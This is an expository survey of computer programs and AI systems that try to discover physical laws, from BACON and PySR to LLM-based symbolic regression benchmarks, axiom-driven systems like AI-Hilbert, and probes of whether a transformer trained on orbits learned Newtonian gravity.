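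A later version could build on its own results. For a fixed amount of gas, for example, pressure times volume is one constant at 300 kelvin and a larger constant at 400 kelvin. The program could treat these constants as new data and find that they are proportional to the temperature, which gives the ideal gas law. In *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, Langley lists this law among the program's rediscoveries, along with Ohm's law for electric currents, Coulomb's law for the force between electric charges, and Galileo's laws for pendulums and falling bodies.

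King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that BACON was important because it showed that a machine could carry out part of scientific discovery as a series of explicit steps, not because it rediscovered these laws. That seems right, but for Kepler's law, that part came late. A planet's distance from the Sun can't be observed directly. Kepler could calculate the distances because he accepted Copernicus's arrangement of the planets, with the Sun in the middle. BACON was given distances that people had already calculated.

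### Evolving a formula

BACON's rules work well for products and powers, but most formulas are more complicated. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University released Eureqa, which searches for formulas by a process modelled on biological evolution. PySR, a more recent program by Miles Cranmer, works similarly, and researchers often compare new methods against it.

Both programs represent a formula as a tree. In the tree for D × √D, the multiplication sign is at the top. One branch leads to D, and the other leads to a square root sign with another D below it. This makes four nodes, and the number of nodes is a simple measure of how complex a formula is. The search then goes roughly as follows:

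- The program generates a population of random trees.
- It adjusts any constants in each formula to fit the data and measures the remaining error.
- It makes new formulas from the better ones, either by changing a node at random or by swapping branches between two trees.
- It discards poor formulas and repeats the process, often for many thousands of rounds.

Suppose the population includes P = D × D. This formula is bad, giving more than twice the true period for Jupiter. But putting a square root over the second D turns it into D × √D, which is Kepler's law. A program that saved only its best formula might have thrown D × D away, so these programs keep a varied population, and PySR evolves several populations side by side.

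The formula with the smallest error is not always the best one. The table compares four formulas on the data for Mercury, Earth and Jupiter, and gives the period each one predicts for Neptune. Neptune is 30.07 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and takes 164.8 years to complete an orbit.

| Formula for P | Nodes | Largest error on the three planets | Prediction for Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
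| D | 1 | 61% | 30 years |
| D × D | 3 | 128% | 904 years |
| D × √D | 4 | 0.05% | 164.9 years |
| 0.279D² + 0.851D − 0.131 | 9 | 0 | 278 years |

The last formula passes exactly through all three points because it has three adjustable numbers, which can be set to fit any three points. But it is already wrong by about 3.5% for Mars, and by more than a century for Neptune. PySR therefore reports the most accurate formula it found at each level of complexity. The user can look for where the error drops sharply, here at four nodes, and ignore longer formulas that are only slightly more accurate.

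### Choosing terms from a list

Many laws of physics describe how a system changes from one moment to the next. Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz designed SINDy for laws of this kind in 2016. (The name stands for "sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics".) The user supplies a library of candidate terms φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and the program assumes that the rate of change is a weighted sum of them:

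dx/dt = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x).

The program looks for weights that fit the data while keeping as many as possible at zero. In *Think like a Scientist*, Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2026) write this as a least-squares problem with a penalty for each weight that isn't zero.

For example, a substance might decay at a rate of half its remaining amount per hour, so the true law is dx/dt = −0.5x, where x is the amount remaining. An experimenter measures rates of −0.52, −0.99, −1.51 and −2.02 when x is 1, 2, 3 and 4. The library of candidate terms contains 1, x and x².

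- Fitting all three terms gives dx/dt = −0.055 − 0.452x − 0.010x².
- The program sets every weight smaller than 0.1 to zero, which leaves only the x term.
- Fitting again with that term alone gives dx/dt = −0.504x.

This is much faster than evolving trees, but the answer has to be a sum of terms from the library. Yang and colleagues point out that SINDy's standard form does not cover one function divided by another, or a function nested inside a sine.

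### Units, symmetry and separability

In 2020 Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published AI Feynman, which breaks a problem into easier ones by using properties that formulas in physics often have.

The program starts with the units of the variables. The time a pendulum takes to make a small swing might depend on its length L, its mass m and the acceleration of gravity g. The only combination of these with units of time is √(L/g), so the formula must be √(L/g) multiplied by a plain number. The mass can't appear in it, and the program only has to find that number.

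AI Feynman also tests for symmetry. The gravitational force between two bodies doesn't change if both move the same distance in the same direction. A program that detects this can replace their two positions with the difference between them, which leaves fewer variables to search over.

A formula is separable if it splits into parts that share no variables. For example, the gravitational pull F on a body is proportional to m/r², which is a function of its mass m multiplied by a function of its distance r. To test for this, the program can take two masses and two distances and see whether

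F(m₁, r₁) × F(m₂, r₂) = F(m₁, r₂) × F(m₂, r₁).

With masses of 1 and 3 and distances of 1 and 2, in units that make the constant 1, the left side is 1 × 0.75 and the right side is 0.25 × 3. Both equal 0.75, so the program can look for the two functions separately. Tests like this need values of F at points that may not have been measured, so AI Feynman first trains a neural network on the data and uses the network's predictions.

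Udrescu and Tegmark tried AI Feynman on 100 equations from the textbook *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*. It recovered all 100, while Eureqa recovered 71. The conditions were very favourable, because Udrescu and Tegmark had calculated the data from the equations, and every table was large and had the right columns. Units and symmetries are also more useful in textbook physics than in, say, ecology.

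### Language models as a source of formulas

Evolutionary programs start from random formulas, although a physicist would rarely try a random formula for a pendulum. Language models have read a lot of physics and can suggest more plausible ones. Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two models of the time, in a repeating cycle:

- A prompt describes the scientific problem and the variables, and includes one or more earlier formulas.
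- The language model writes new formulas as short computer programs, with blanks in place of the numbers.
- An ordinary numerical optimiser fills in the blanks to match the data and calculates the error.
- The system stores the formulas that improve on earlier ones and puts a few of them in the next prompt.

The language model therefore proposes only the shape of the formula. It doesn't have to do the arithmetic, at which GPT-3.5 was poor.

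This created a problem for testing. On the Feynman equations, LLM-SR often reached a low error in fewer than 20 rounds, which Shojaee and colleagues took as a sign that the models were reciting formulas from memory. A model that has read Newton's law of gravitation many times may need only the names of the variables to recall it. Researchers call this contamination, meaning that the model's training data already contained the answers to the test. Shojaee and colleagues therefore made up four problems, including one about an oscillating object with forces that appear in no textbook. LLM-SR did better than the older programs on these problems.

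Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, extended this to 239 problems of two kinds. The 111 problems in LSR-Transform are rearranged Feynman equations. For instance, a problem might ask for the distance between two masses instead of the force between them. They left out any rearranged equation that a language model could produce without seeing the data.

The other 128 problems, called LSR-Synth, add invented terms to known equations from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. For example, if A is the concentration of a substance in a chemical reaction, −kA is a familiar term for the reaction rate and kA²/(1 + βA⁴) is an invented one. GPT-4o suggested the terms and judged whether each combination was new. Two experts then checked that the results were plausible.

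Symbolic accuracy is the share of problems on which the program finds a formula with the right structure, whatever the values of its constants. The best result on LSR-Transform was 31.5%, from LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini. On LSR-Synth the best results were 28.1% in materials science, 25.3% in biology, 11.1% in chemistry and 9.9% in physics. Without access to the data, the language models scored at most 7.2% on LSR-Transform and near zero on LSR-Synth, so the precautions against recall seem to have worked fairly well.

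### Results in 2026

Newer systems use language models. *SR-Scientist* describes an agent that writes its own code to analyse the data and test equations. Yang and colleagues' KeplerAgent uses a language model to test for symmetries and then choose the settings for PySR or SINDy. KeplerAgent reached 42.3% on LSR-Transform, counting the best of three runs.

There is some evidence that language models are more useful for guiding a search than for writing the formulas. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) compares the two roles on the AI Feynman equations. On average, about 96% of predictions were within 10% of the right value when the model guided PySR, 89% when it wrote the equations itself, and 92% when PySR worked alone. But the results varied so much between equations that these gaps may not mean much, and the models had probably seen the equations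 before.

LSR-Synth is a better test in this respect. In the table, a formula counts as a numerical success if at least about 95% of its predictions are within 1% of the true values, for inputs from the same range as the training data. The scores are for the current version's 129 problems, one more than in the original. In *RISR*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name, designed to show a language model where its current formula goes wrong.

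| Method | Language model | Numerical success | Symbolic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | None | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| LLM-SR | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 41.1% | 5.4% |
| SR-Scientist | GPT-OSS-120B | 63.6% | 7.0% |
| RISR | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 63.6% | 13.2% |
| Fixed library | None | 77.7% | 19.8% |

The last row comes from Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*. Their program isn't told what the variables mean. It starts with a fixed list of powers, products and common functions such as sines and exponentials, and builds an equation by repeatedly adding the term that reduces the error most. The list has at most 60 terms for problems with up to three variables. The program beat every published result that Yao and colleagues compared it with.

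Yao and colleagues then let a language model propose the terms. It succeeded numerically on 50% of the problems with descriptions of the variables and 41% without them, so scientific knowledge helped. But adding the model's suggestions to the full list made almost no difference. The suggestions helped only after Yao and colleagues cut the list to powers and products. Adding them to that shorter list raised the success rate from 28% to 58%. Although the invented equations are new, most of them are built from familiar parts.

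This result undermines the use of a high score on LSR-Synth as evidence that a language model contributed scientific insight. Yao and colleagues say it doesn't show that language models are useless for finding equations. They tested one benchmark, and the methods in the table had different amounts of computing time. The symbolic scores are also only roughly comparable, because different language models judged them under slightly different rules.

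How a system organises its search can matter more than which language model it uses. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Design SR Solvers*, started with a simple setup in which a language model directed PySR, and it succeeded numerically on 5% of LSR-Synth. Software then improved the instructions and the order of the steps, and the success rate rose to 65% with the same language model. In RISR, much of the improvement came from fitting the constants better, which raised the rate from 36% to 60% before the system corrected the formula further.

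All these systems use open-weight models much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a system built on a leading model might do considerably better. Li, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, but only to judge whether RISR's formulas were right.

The gap between the two columns of scores matters more for physics than the ranking. RISR gave accurate numbers on almost two-thirds of the problems but found the right structure on only about one in eight. *EvoMO-SR* (2026), which tests another new method, also finds that no method reached satisfactory symbolic accuracy. A formula with the wrong structure can work well inside the range of the data and fail outside it, as the nine-node formula for the planets did at Neptune.

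### Why the search is hard

A few variables and operations can make an enormous number of formulas. With two variables, one constant and the four operations of arithmetic, there are 36 formulas that combine two quantities, about 870,000 that combine five, and 75 trillion that combine ten. (This counts D + P and P + D separately.) Marco Virgolin and Solon Pissis proved in 2022 that symbolic regression is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every case quickly.

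Users therefore have to narrow the search, and Yang and colleagues describe how much the results depend on the users' choices. If the user leaves out the exponential function, a program can't find a law that needs it. If the user allows every possibly relevant function, the program may never reach the right formula. Experts usually make these choices using what they already know, such as which quantities are conserved. Some newer systems try to choose their own variables or reason from axioms, but BACON, PySR and SINDy all work on columns of data that people supply.

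Errors in the data cause further trouble, especially in equations for rates of change. Suppose someone records an object's position every tenth of a second, with an error of up to one millimetre. The speed calculated from two neighbouring positions can be wrong by two centimetres per second. The acceleration, calculated from three positions, can be wrong by 40 centimetres per second per second, which is about 4% of the acceleration of a falling stone. For a slowly moving object, this error might be larger than the acceleration itself.

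Infinitely many formulas also fit any given set of measurements. Preferring short formulas is a reasonable way to choose among them, but it is an assumption about the world, and it depends on what the program counts as short. Hall's law of gravity, which changes the power of 2 in Newton's law to 2.00000016, is just as short and fits Mercury's orbit better. Einstein's equations would be very complicated if a program had to write them out in terms of distances and speeds.

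### The radiation data of 1900

Planck's problem would have suited these programs well. Suppose that somebody had given PySR the Berlin measurements as a table, with columns for the frequency ν, the temperature T and the energy u of the radiation. In this form, Wien's formula and Planck's are

u = aν³/e^(bν/T) and u = aν³/(e^(bν/T) − 1),

where a and b are constants to fit. Wien's formula makes a tree of 12 nodes and Planck's makes one of 14.

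How well the program could tell Wien's formula from Planck's depends on the range of the data. When hν/kT is 5, Wien's formula is only 0.7% below Planck's, so with ordinary measurement errors a program would return Wien's because it is shorter. When hν/kT is 1, Wien's formula is 37% too low, and at 0.1 it is 90% too low. Rubens's measurements at long wavelengths would therefore have ruled it out, and the program would only have needed to insert "− 1" to correct it. PySR would probably have found Planck's formula in October 1900 if it had exponentials to work with.

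A program that relied on units could not have found Planck's radiation law from only the frequency ν, the temperature T, Boltzmann's constant k and the speed of light c. The only combination of these with the right units is ν²kT/c³, which is the classical formula. To get any other formula, the program would need a new constant with its own units, such as Planck's h. AI Feynman did recover Planck's law as one of its 100 equations, but its data for that law included a column for h.

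Planck's choice of a quantity derived from entropy also made his search easier. BACON or PySR could have added the two terms as he did, but somebody would have had to give the program that quantity first.

Shalyt and colleagues put BACON, Eureqa and SINDy at the same level as Kepler's laws, because these programs extract equations from data without the principles that would explain them. Given the blackbody data of 1900, they would have produced the formula Planck presented that October, with two fitted constants. To get from that formula to energy units of hν, Planck needed Boltzmann's counting method, which was not in the data.

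## Can programs find the concepts and principles behind an equation?

Symbolic regression leaves people to choose the quantities that go into the table and to explain why the resulting formula holds. Several programs now attempt one of these jobs. They have found useful variables, defined mass and energy, and worked out which law was missing from a theory. But researchers have mostly tested them on problems with known answers, and have supplied many of the ideas a discoverer would have needed.

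### Sun-centred angles

Seen from Earth, Mars usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but every 26 months it reverses for about ten weeks. The motions are much simpler when measured from the Sun, with Earth advancing about 0.99 degrees a day and Mars about 0.52. Copernicus simplified astronomy by describing the planets with these angles, which nobody on Earth can observe directly.

In 2020 Raban Iten and colleagues published SciNet, a neural network that looks for such quantities by compression. One part, the encoder, reduces the observations to a few numbers, and another, the decoder, uses only those numbers to answer questions about the system, such as where a planet will be later. The decoder can answer well only if the numbers contain all the information the questions require.

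To test SciNet on Copernicus's problem, Iten and colleagues simulated the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, once a week throughout Copernicus's life. SciNet needed only two numbers to predict these directions, and each was a combination of Earth's and Mars's angles around the Sun. Iten and colleagues did not build in the fact that the Sun is in the middle, but they did build in the assumption that the hidden quantities change at a constant rate. This is a strong hint, because the angles change at a constant rate when measured around the Sun but not when measured around Earth.

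### Hidden quantities that follow an equation

Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, dropped the assumption of constant rates. They assumed only that the hidden quantities obey some differential equation, which a second neural network has to learn. Their system works as follows:

- The encoder turns the observations into starting values for a few hidden numbers.
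- The second network takes the current hidden numbers and calculates how fast each one is changing.
- An ordinary numerical solver uses these rates to move the numbers forward. If a number is 2.0 and rising by 0.5 per second, it will be about 2.05 a tenth of a second later.
- The decoder turns the hidden numbers at each moment into predicted observations.
- Training adjusts all three networks to make the predictions more accurate.

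Li, Gu and Wu trained versions of the system with different numbers of hidden quantities and chose the smallest number that did not make the predictions much worse. They tested the system on simulated data for four problems from the history of physics.

| Problem | Observations | Hidden numbers | What the numbers were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus | Directions of the Sun and Mars from Earth | 2 | Mixtures of the two planets' angles around the Sun |
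| Newton | Distance of an orbiting body from the centre | 2 | Mixtures of the distance and its rate of change |
| Schrödinger | Density of a quantum particle along a line | 2 | Mixtures of the wave function and its slope |
| Pauli | Density of silver atoms in a magnetic field | 4 | Mixtures of two wave functions and their slopes |

In the Copernicus problem, the learned rates were constant, which was correct for the simulated planets because they moved in perfect circles at steady speeds. The real Mars moves through about 45% more degrees per day when it is closest to the Sun than when it is farthest away, which is the kind of irregularity Kepler had to explain.

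For the Schrödinger problem, Li, Gu and Wu generated 2,000 random potentials. A potential V describes the forces on a particle at each position x. They used a simplified form of Schrödinger's equation,

d²ψ/dx² = Vψ,

to calculate the wave function ψ for each potential, and squared it to get the density, which says how likely the particle is to be at each position. The network received the potentials and the densities, but not ψ.

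Its two hidden numbers were nevertheless mixtures of ψ and the slope of ψ, and the rates it had learned matched the equation to within about 1%. The density ρ and its slope could also have described the data, but they obey a more complicated equation, d²ρ/dx² = (dρ/dx)²/2ρ + 2Vρ, which divides by zero wherever the density vanishes. This may be why training led to the wave function instead.

So the network found a quantity that nobody can observe, which ordinary symbolic regression does not do. However, it didn't write down an equation. Li, Gu and Wu recognised ψ by comparing the hidden numbers with the wave functions they had used to make the data. A physicist who had never heard of wave functions would have seen only two unfamiliar curves. To separate ψ from its slope, the researchers had to tell the network that the equation involved a second derivative. The problem also covered only a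 small part of quantum mechanics. The particle had one fixed energy and nothing changed with time, so the network could not have found discrete energy levels.

The Pauli problem concerned spin, a property of electrons that makes a beam of silver atoms split in two in an uneven magnetic field. Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach observed the split in 1922. Li, Gu and Wu simulated a uniform field, which doesn't split the beam, and the network still needed four hidden numbers instead of two. This suggests that such a network could detect a hidden property before an experiment made it obvious, at least when the data are this clean.

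### Conserved quantities and symmetries

Some of the most useful quantities in physics, such as total energy, are conserved, which means they stay the same as a system changes. Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark's AI Poincaré, published in 2021, starts by working out how many conserved quantities a system has. A planet moving in a plane has a state of four numbers, two for its position and two for its velocity. In Newton's theory a single planet repeats the same ellipse, so its states form a one-dimensional curve. Four minus one leaves three conserved quantities, which are the planet's energy, its angular momentum and the direction in which the ellipse points. AI Poincaré estimates the dimension from the data, and symbolic regression can then search for formulas for the conserved quantities.

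In general relativity the ellipse slowly turns, so the states eventually cover a two-dimensional surface and only two conserved quantities remain. Counting conserved quantities can therefore distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's in principle. In practice, the relativistic effect would take about three million years to turn Mercury's ellipse once, so the ellipse's direction would look almost constant over any realistic period of observation.

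Conserved quantities are related to symmetries, which are changes that leave the laws of physics the same. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that, in a very wide class of theories, every continuous symmetry has a corresponding conserved quantity. Energy is conserved because the laws are the same at all times, and angular momentum because they are the same in all directions. In 2022 Krish Desai, Benjamin Nachman and Jesse Thaler looked for symmetries by training one neural network to transform a set of data and another to distinguish the transformed data from the original. If the second network can't distinguish them, the transformation is a symmetry of the data.

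Einstein used symmetry differently, by requiring every law to satisfy the principle of relativity, including the law of gravity, which did not yet do so.

### Mass and energy from simulated experiments

AI-Newton starts with positions, lengths and times, and builds other quantities out of them. Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Newton*, tested it on 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes, and added random errors to the measurements. The program had no columns for velocity, mass, force or energy. It analyses one experiment at a time:

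- It picks an experiment and a few of the quantities it has so far, leaving slow and complicated experiments until later.
- It searches for a combination of quantities that stays constant or always equals zero.
- If this law also holds in other experiments, the program stores it as a general law.
- If an existing general law fails in the current experiment, the program tries to repair it by adding a simple term.
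- It deletes laws that follow from simpler ones, and gives names to new quantities that seem useful, especially conserved ones.

Velocity is easy to define as the rate at which position changes. To define mass, the program hangs a ball from a standard spring and records how far the spring stretches. It stores this procedure as the definition, so it can use the ball's mass in any other experiment.

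The program arrived at the concept of energy by modifying a law that failed in a new case. When elastic balls collide, the total of mv² (mass times speed squared) over all the balls is the same before and after. This total can change when a ball is attached to a spring. For example, a 1-kilogram ball might be held at rest on a spring of stiffness k = 100 newtons per metre, stretched by x = 0.1 metres. When released, the ball speeds up until the spring is back to its natural length, so mv² rises from zero.

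| Stretch x (metres) | mv² | kx² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total becomes constant again when the term kx² is added. Adding terms for gravity then gives a law that covers all the experiments. Physicists define energy as half of this total, and AI-Newton's laws differed from the textbook ones by the same factor of 2.

Over as many as 1,200 rounds, AI-Newton found an average of about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law and the conservation of energy. The order of discovery varied between runs, and AI-Newton still made the important discoveries when some experiments were removed at random.

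Fang and colleagues built some physical knowledge into the system, although they describe it as having none. They supplied the types of object, the idea that an object can have a permanent property, and the rule that a conserved quantity is probably worth naming. They also supplied an operation that calculates forces from how energy changes from place to place. All the data came from Newton's equations, so a short list of laws was certain to work.

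AI-Newton also came across the clue that led Einstein to general relativity, which is that gravitational and inertial mass are equal. It could define a ball's mass by how far the ball stretches a hanging spring, which depends on gravitational mass, or by how fast the ball oscillates on a spring, which depends on inertial mass. The program found that the two definitions always gave the same number. Einstein asked why they agreed, but AI-Newton discarded one of them, which makes sense for a program designed to keep its list of concepts short.

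### Combining data with axioms

A formula is easier to trust if it follows from what physicists already accept. Cristina Cornelio and colleagues used this idea in *AI Descartes* (2021). Their program first uses symbolic regression to propose formulas that fit the data. A reasoning module then checks which formulas follow from axioms, which are equations the user supplies as background theory. If none does, the module measures how far each formula is from the theory.

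This is especially helpful when data are scarce. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023) reports that AI Feynman recovered only 40 of 81 textbook equations from ten slightly noisy measurements each, instead of the 100,000 perfect ones in its original test. The regression part of AI-Descartes recovered 49.

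Cory-Wright and colleagues' own program, AI-Hilbert, uses the data and the axioms at the same time. It requires every axiom to be a polynomial, containing only sums, products and whole-number powers, and writes each as an expression that equals zero. Multiplying these expressions by anything and adding the results still gives zero, so every such sum follows from the axioms. The program searches for a sum in which the unmeasured quantities cancel out and the rest fits the data.

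One of their examples is Einstein's formula for how much a moving clock slows down. The clock consists of two mirrors a distance d apart, with a flash of light bouncing between them. A tick is one round trip, which takes a time t₀ when the clock is at rest and t when it moves sideways at speed v. In the moving clock the light has to travel along a slanted path, of length L each way. The main axioms are:

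- Light in the clock at rest travels at speed c: ct₀ − 2d = 0.
- Light in the moving clock also travels at speed c: ct − 2L = 0.
- Pythagoras' theorem gives the slanted path: 4L² − 4d² − v²t² = 0.

Multiply the first by −(ct₀ + 2d) and the second by (ct + 2L), then add both to the third. The distances d and L cancel, leaving

c²t² − c²t₀² − v²t² = 0, or t = t₀/√(1 − v²/c²).

At 60% of the speed of light, the moving clock therefore takes 1.25 times as long to tick. The list of multipliers is a proof that anyone can check.

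Cory-Wright and colleagues then added a wrong axiom. In Newton's physics, light from a moving source would pick up the source's sideways speed, so it would travel at √(c² + v²). This gives t²(c² + v²) − 4L² = 0 in place of the second axiom. A similar calculation then gives t = t₀, so the clock doesn't slow down. AI-Hilbert had to leave out one of the two conflicting axioms. Using measurements from atomic clocks, it rejected Newton's axiom and returned Einstein's formula in six seconds.

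So the program can use data to choose between principles, even when the principles are about things that the data don't include. But people had written down the two principles it chose between, and one of them was Einstein's. Nobody in 1905 could have come close to making the measurements either, because a clock moving at 10 metres per second loses only about one second in 57 million years.

In another test, the wrong axiom was a version of Kepler's third law that leaves out the mass of the lighter body. This version is a good approximation for a planet and its star, but it makes the period 41% too long for two stars of equal mass. Given data on four pairs of stars, AI-Hilbert rejected it and derived the full law. Cory-Wright and colleagues also removed correct axioms to see how much data would replace them. With all five axioms, the program derived Kepler's law without any data. It needed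 at least 46 perfect measurements without the axiom that defines the centre of mass, and at least 71 without any axioms.

AI-Hilbert can derive results within general relativity. When Cory-Wright and colleagues included a simplified equation from Einstein's theory among the axioms, the program derived the formula for the power that two orbiting bodies lose as gravitational waves. AI Feynman and Eureqa had failed to find this formula from data. The derivation took about four hours on a machine with 640 gigabytes of memory, and nearly all of that time was spent setting up the problem.

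### Working back to a missing law

If a formula fits the data but doesn't follow from the accepted theory, the theory may be incomplete. In *AI Noether*, Srivastava, Dash and colleagues (2025) built a program that looks for the missing axiom. They describe this as automating abduction.

Kepler's third law shows how the method works. A planet of mass m moves in a circular orbit of radius r and period p around the Sun, whose mass M is so large that the Sun hardly moves. In units that remove the factor of 4π², Kepler's law is GMp² = r³, and the force needed to keep the planet in this orbit is F = mr/p². Suppose nobody knows the law of gravitation.

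- Rearranging the second equation gives Fp² = mr.
- Multiplying both sides by r² gives Fp²r² = mr³.
- Kepler's law lets one replace r³ with GMp², which gives Fp²r² = GMmp².
- Moving everything to one side gives p²(Fr² − GMm) = 0.

If a product is zero, one of its factors must be zero. A planet's period is not zero, so F = GMm/r², which is Newton's law of gravitation. The program does the same with much larger systems of equations. It splits their solutions into separate pieces, takes the equations that define each piece, and tests whether adding one of those equations to the theory is enough to derive the formula.

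Srivastava and colleagues tried this with nine sets of axioms, removing one axiom at a time, and the program recovered 53 out of 55, including all five behind Einstein's formula for moving clocks. It did much worse when they removed two or three axioms at once, succeeding with 37 of 100 combinations. For example, it could not explain Kepler's law when both the law of gravitation and the formula for the force that keeps a planet in a circular orbit were missing. Srivastava and colleagues explain that a single formula usually doesn't contain enough information to determine several missing axioms, so the program would have to be given more than one formula to explain.

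The program was given a lot of help in finding Newton's law. Kepler's own third law contains only distances and periods, but the version given to the program also contained the masses and the constant G, and the other axioms already referred to a gravitational force. The program can only find relations between quantities that already appear in its equations, so it couldn't have introduced curved spacetime, or even the idea of a force. Like AI-Hilbert, it is limited to polynomials, whereas Einstein's and Schrödinger's equations involve rates of change. Both groups suggest extending their methods to differential equations.

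### Einstein's reasoning as a set of rules

Lorentz had some of the equations of special relativity years before Einstein, but he understood them differently. A program that only manipulates equations would miss this difference. In *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, Aguilar and Aguirre (2025) propose representing it with types, which in logic and programming are labels for kinds of things, such as numbers or text. They attach types such as "artificial" and "empirical" to physical quantities and write rules for passing these labels from one quantity to another.

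Their main example starts with a small effect that astronomers have known about since the 1720s. Because the Earth is moving, a telescope must tilt forward by about 20 arcseconds to catch the light of a star directly overhead, much as someone running through rain tilts an umbrella forward. The principle of relativity says that one could equally treat the Earth as at rest and the star as moving. To get the right tilt in that case, Lorentz replaced the time t with a "local time", t − ux/c², where u is the relative speed and x is the position along the direction of motion. He considered this a mathematical device. Aguilar and Aguirre follow Norton's reconstruction of how Einstein may have come to see it as real time:

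- Local time starts with the label "artificial".
- A light wave calculated from local time inherits this label.
- The same formula describes the tilted starlight that astronomers see, so it also has the label "empirical".
- When two identical expressions have different labels, a rule called concept change lets the expression have both.
- Another rule passes both labels back to local time. If local time is at least partly real, then time may depend on motion.

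They also programmed a computer to search for this argument. It had to find a sequence of eight steps, each chosen from six operations, which allows up to 1.7 million sequences. With extra restrictions on which steps it could take, the best search method found the argument within about 35 attempts on every run. Without them, a method guided by a neural network needed up to about 560 attempts, and two simpler methods almost always failed even after 1,000.

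The program's task was much easier than Einstein's, because it was given both the two labelled statements to start from and the conclusion to reach. Aguilar and Aguirre acknowledge this, and suggest that later versions could aim for any conclusion that meets certain conditions. They hope to build assistants that help physicists develop concepts, the way existing software helps with algebra.

Their other example is the beam of light that Einstein imagined riding alongside. To such a rider, the light ought to look like a frozen wave, which at any single instant has the same formula as a moving wave. The rule of concept change would therefore allow light to be both moving and frozen. Einstein instead concluded that frozen light waves don't exist. Aguilar and Aguirre represent this conclusion with another rule, concept distinction, which also applies when two identical expressions have different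 labels, but keeps one and rejects the other. The more basic difficulty is that their system does not determine which rule to use. In their account, Einstein rejected frozen waves because he had felt since the age of sixteen that they could not be real.

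## Does a neural network that predicts accurately contain a law?

Unlike PySR, AI-Newton and AI-Hilbert, the best-known AI systems in science do not produce equations. GraphCast, for example, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, calculates the state six hours from now, and repeats the step to forecast further ahead. Conventional forecasting programs solve the equations of moving air, whereas GraphCast uses only the millions of settings it learned from past weather, and nobody can read a law from those settings. Shalyt and colleagues note that systems like this still often beat conventional programs.

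A network could still contain a law in a form that people can't easily see. Researchers have looked for one mainly in networks that predict orbits, because they already know the law that governs orbits.

### Fitting a curve without a formula

A common type of network builds its answers out of many short straight lines. Suppose somebody trains one to predict a planet's orbital period from its distance from the Sun, using thousands of imaginary planets between the orbits of Mercury and Saturn. With enough lines, the network can follow Kepler's third law almost perfectly over that range, although nothing in it squares the period or cubes the distance. Beyond Saturn it continues the last line, which rises by about 4.6 years for each astronomical unit, so it gives Neptune a period of about 125 years instead of 165. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues point out in *Discovering Symbolic Models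 from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020) that this type of network generally extrapolates in straight lines.

Physics-informed neural networks are different because people give them the equations. *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis, 2017) introduced the name. For example, a chemist might already know that a substance decays at a rate of half its remaining amount, x, per hour, so dx/dt + 0.5x = 0. Training then reduces two errors: the gap between the network's curve and the measurements, and the amount by which the curve violates the equation. The program can check the second error even at times without measurements. If the curve has x = 2 and is falling by 0.8 per hour, the left side should be zero but is −0.8 + 1.0 = 0.2, so training adjusts the network to reduce it.

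These networks can also estimate an unknown number in the equation, such as the 0.5. But somebody has to supply the rest of the equation, so finding a law inside such a network is not a discovery.

### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could get from Kepler's description of orbits to Newton's law of gravity by itself. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict a planet's next position much as a language model predicts the next word. The network had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. These sequences contained 20 billion tokens, the units that a transformer reads and predicts. One of 7,000 tokens represented each coordinate of a planet's position, and each token covered a range of about two million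 kilometres.

On solar systems outside its training data, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had stayed where it was.

In Newton's theory, the future of a solar system depends only on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues designed a test, the inductive bias probe, of whether the network used this state when it had to generalise from little data:

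- They invented a quantity that depends simply on the state, such as a weighted sum of positions and velocities.
- They gave the network the value of this quantity for 100 examples and trained it a little further, which is called fine-tuning.
- They asked for the value on other orbits.
- They repeated this for 100 invented quantities, starting again from the original network each time.
- They checked whether orbits in similar states got similar answers, as they did from a simple model that received the state directly.

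The transformer did badly. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Five wrong laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on a planet. Its predictions for our solar system were poor, with 1% of the true forces as examples. They fine-tuned it again on about 10,000 simulated systems and used PySR to look for a formula behind its predictions. They did this for five random samples, which they called galaxies.

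| Sample | Formula for the force F |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five equations don't contain the distance r, so the force would be the same however far the planet was from its star. When Vafa and colleagues replaced the transformer with a very simple model that had access to the true state, PySR found Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible for a model that had the right variables.

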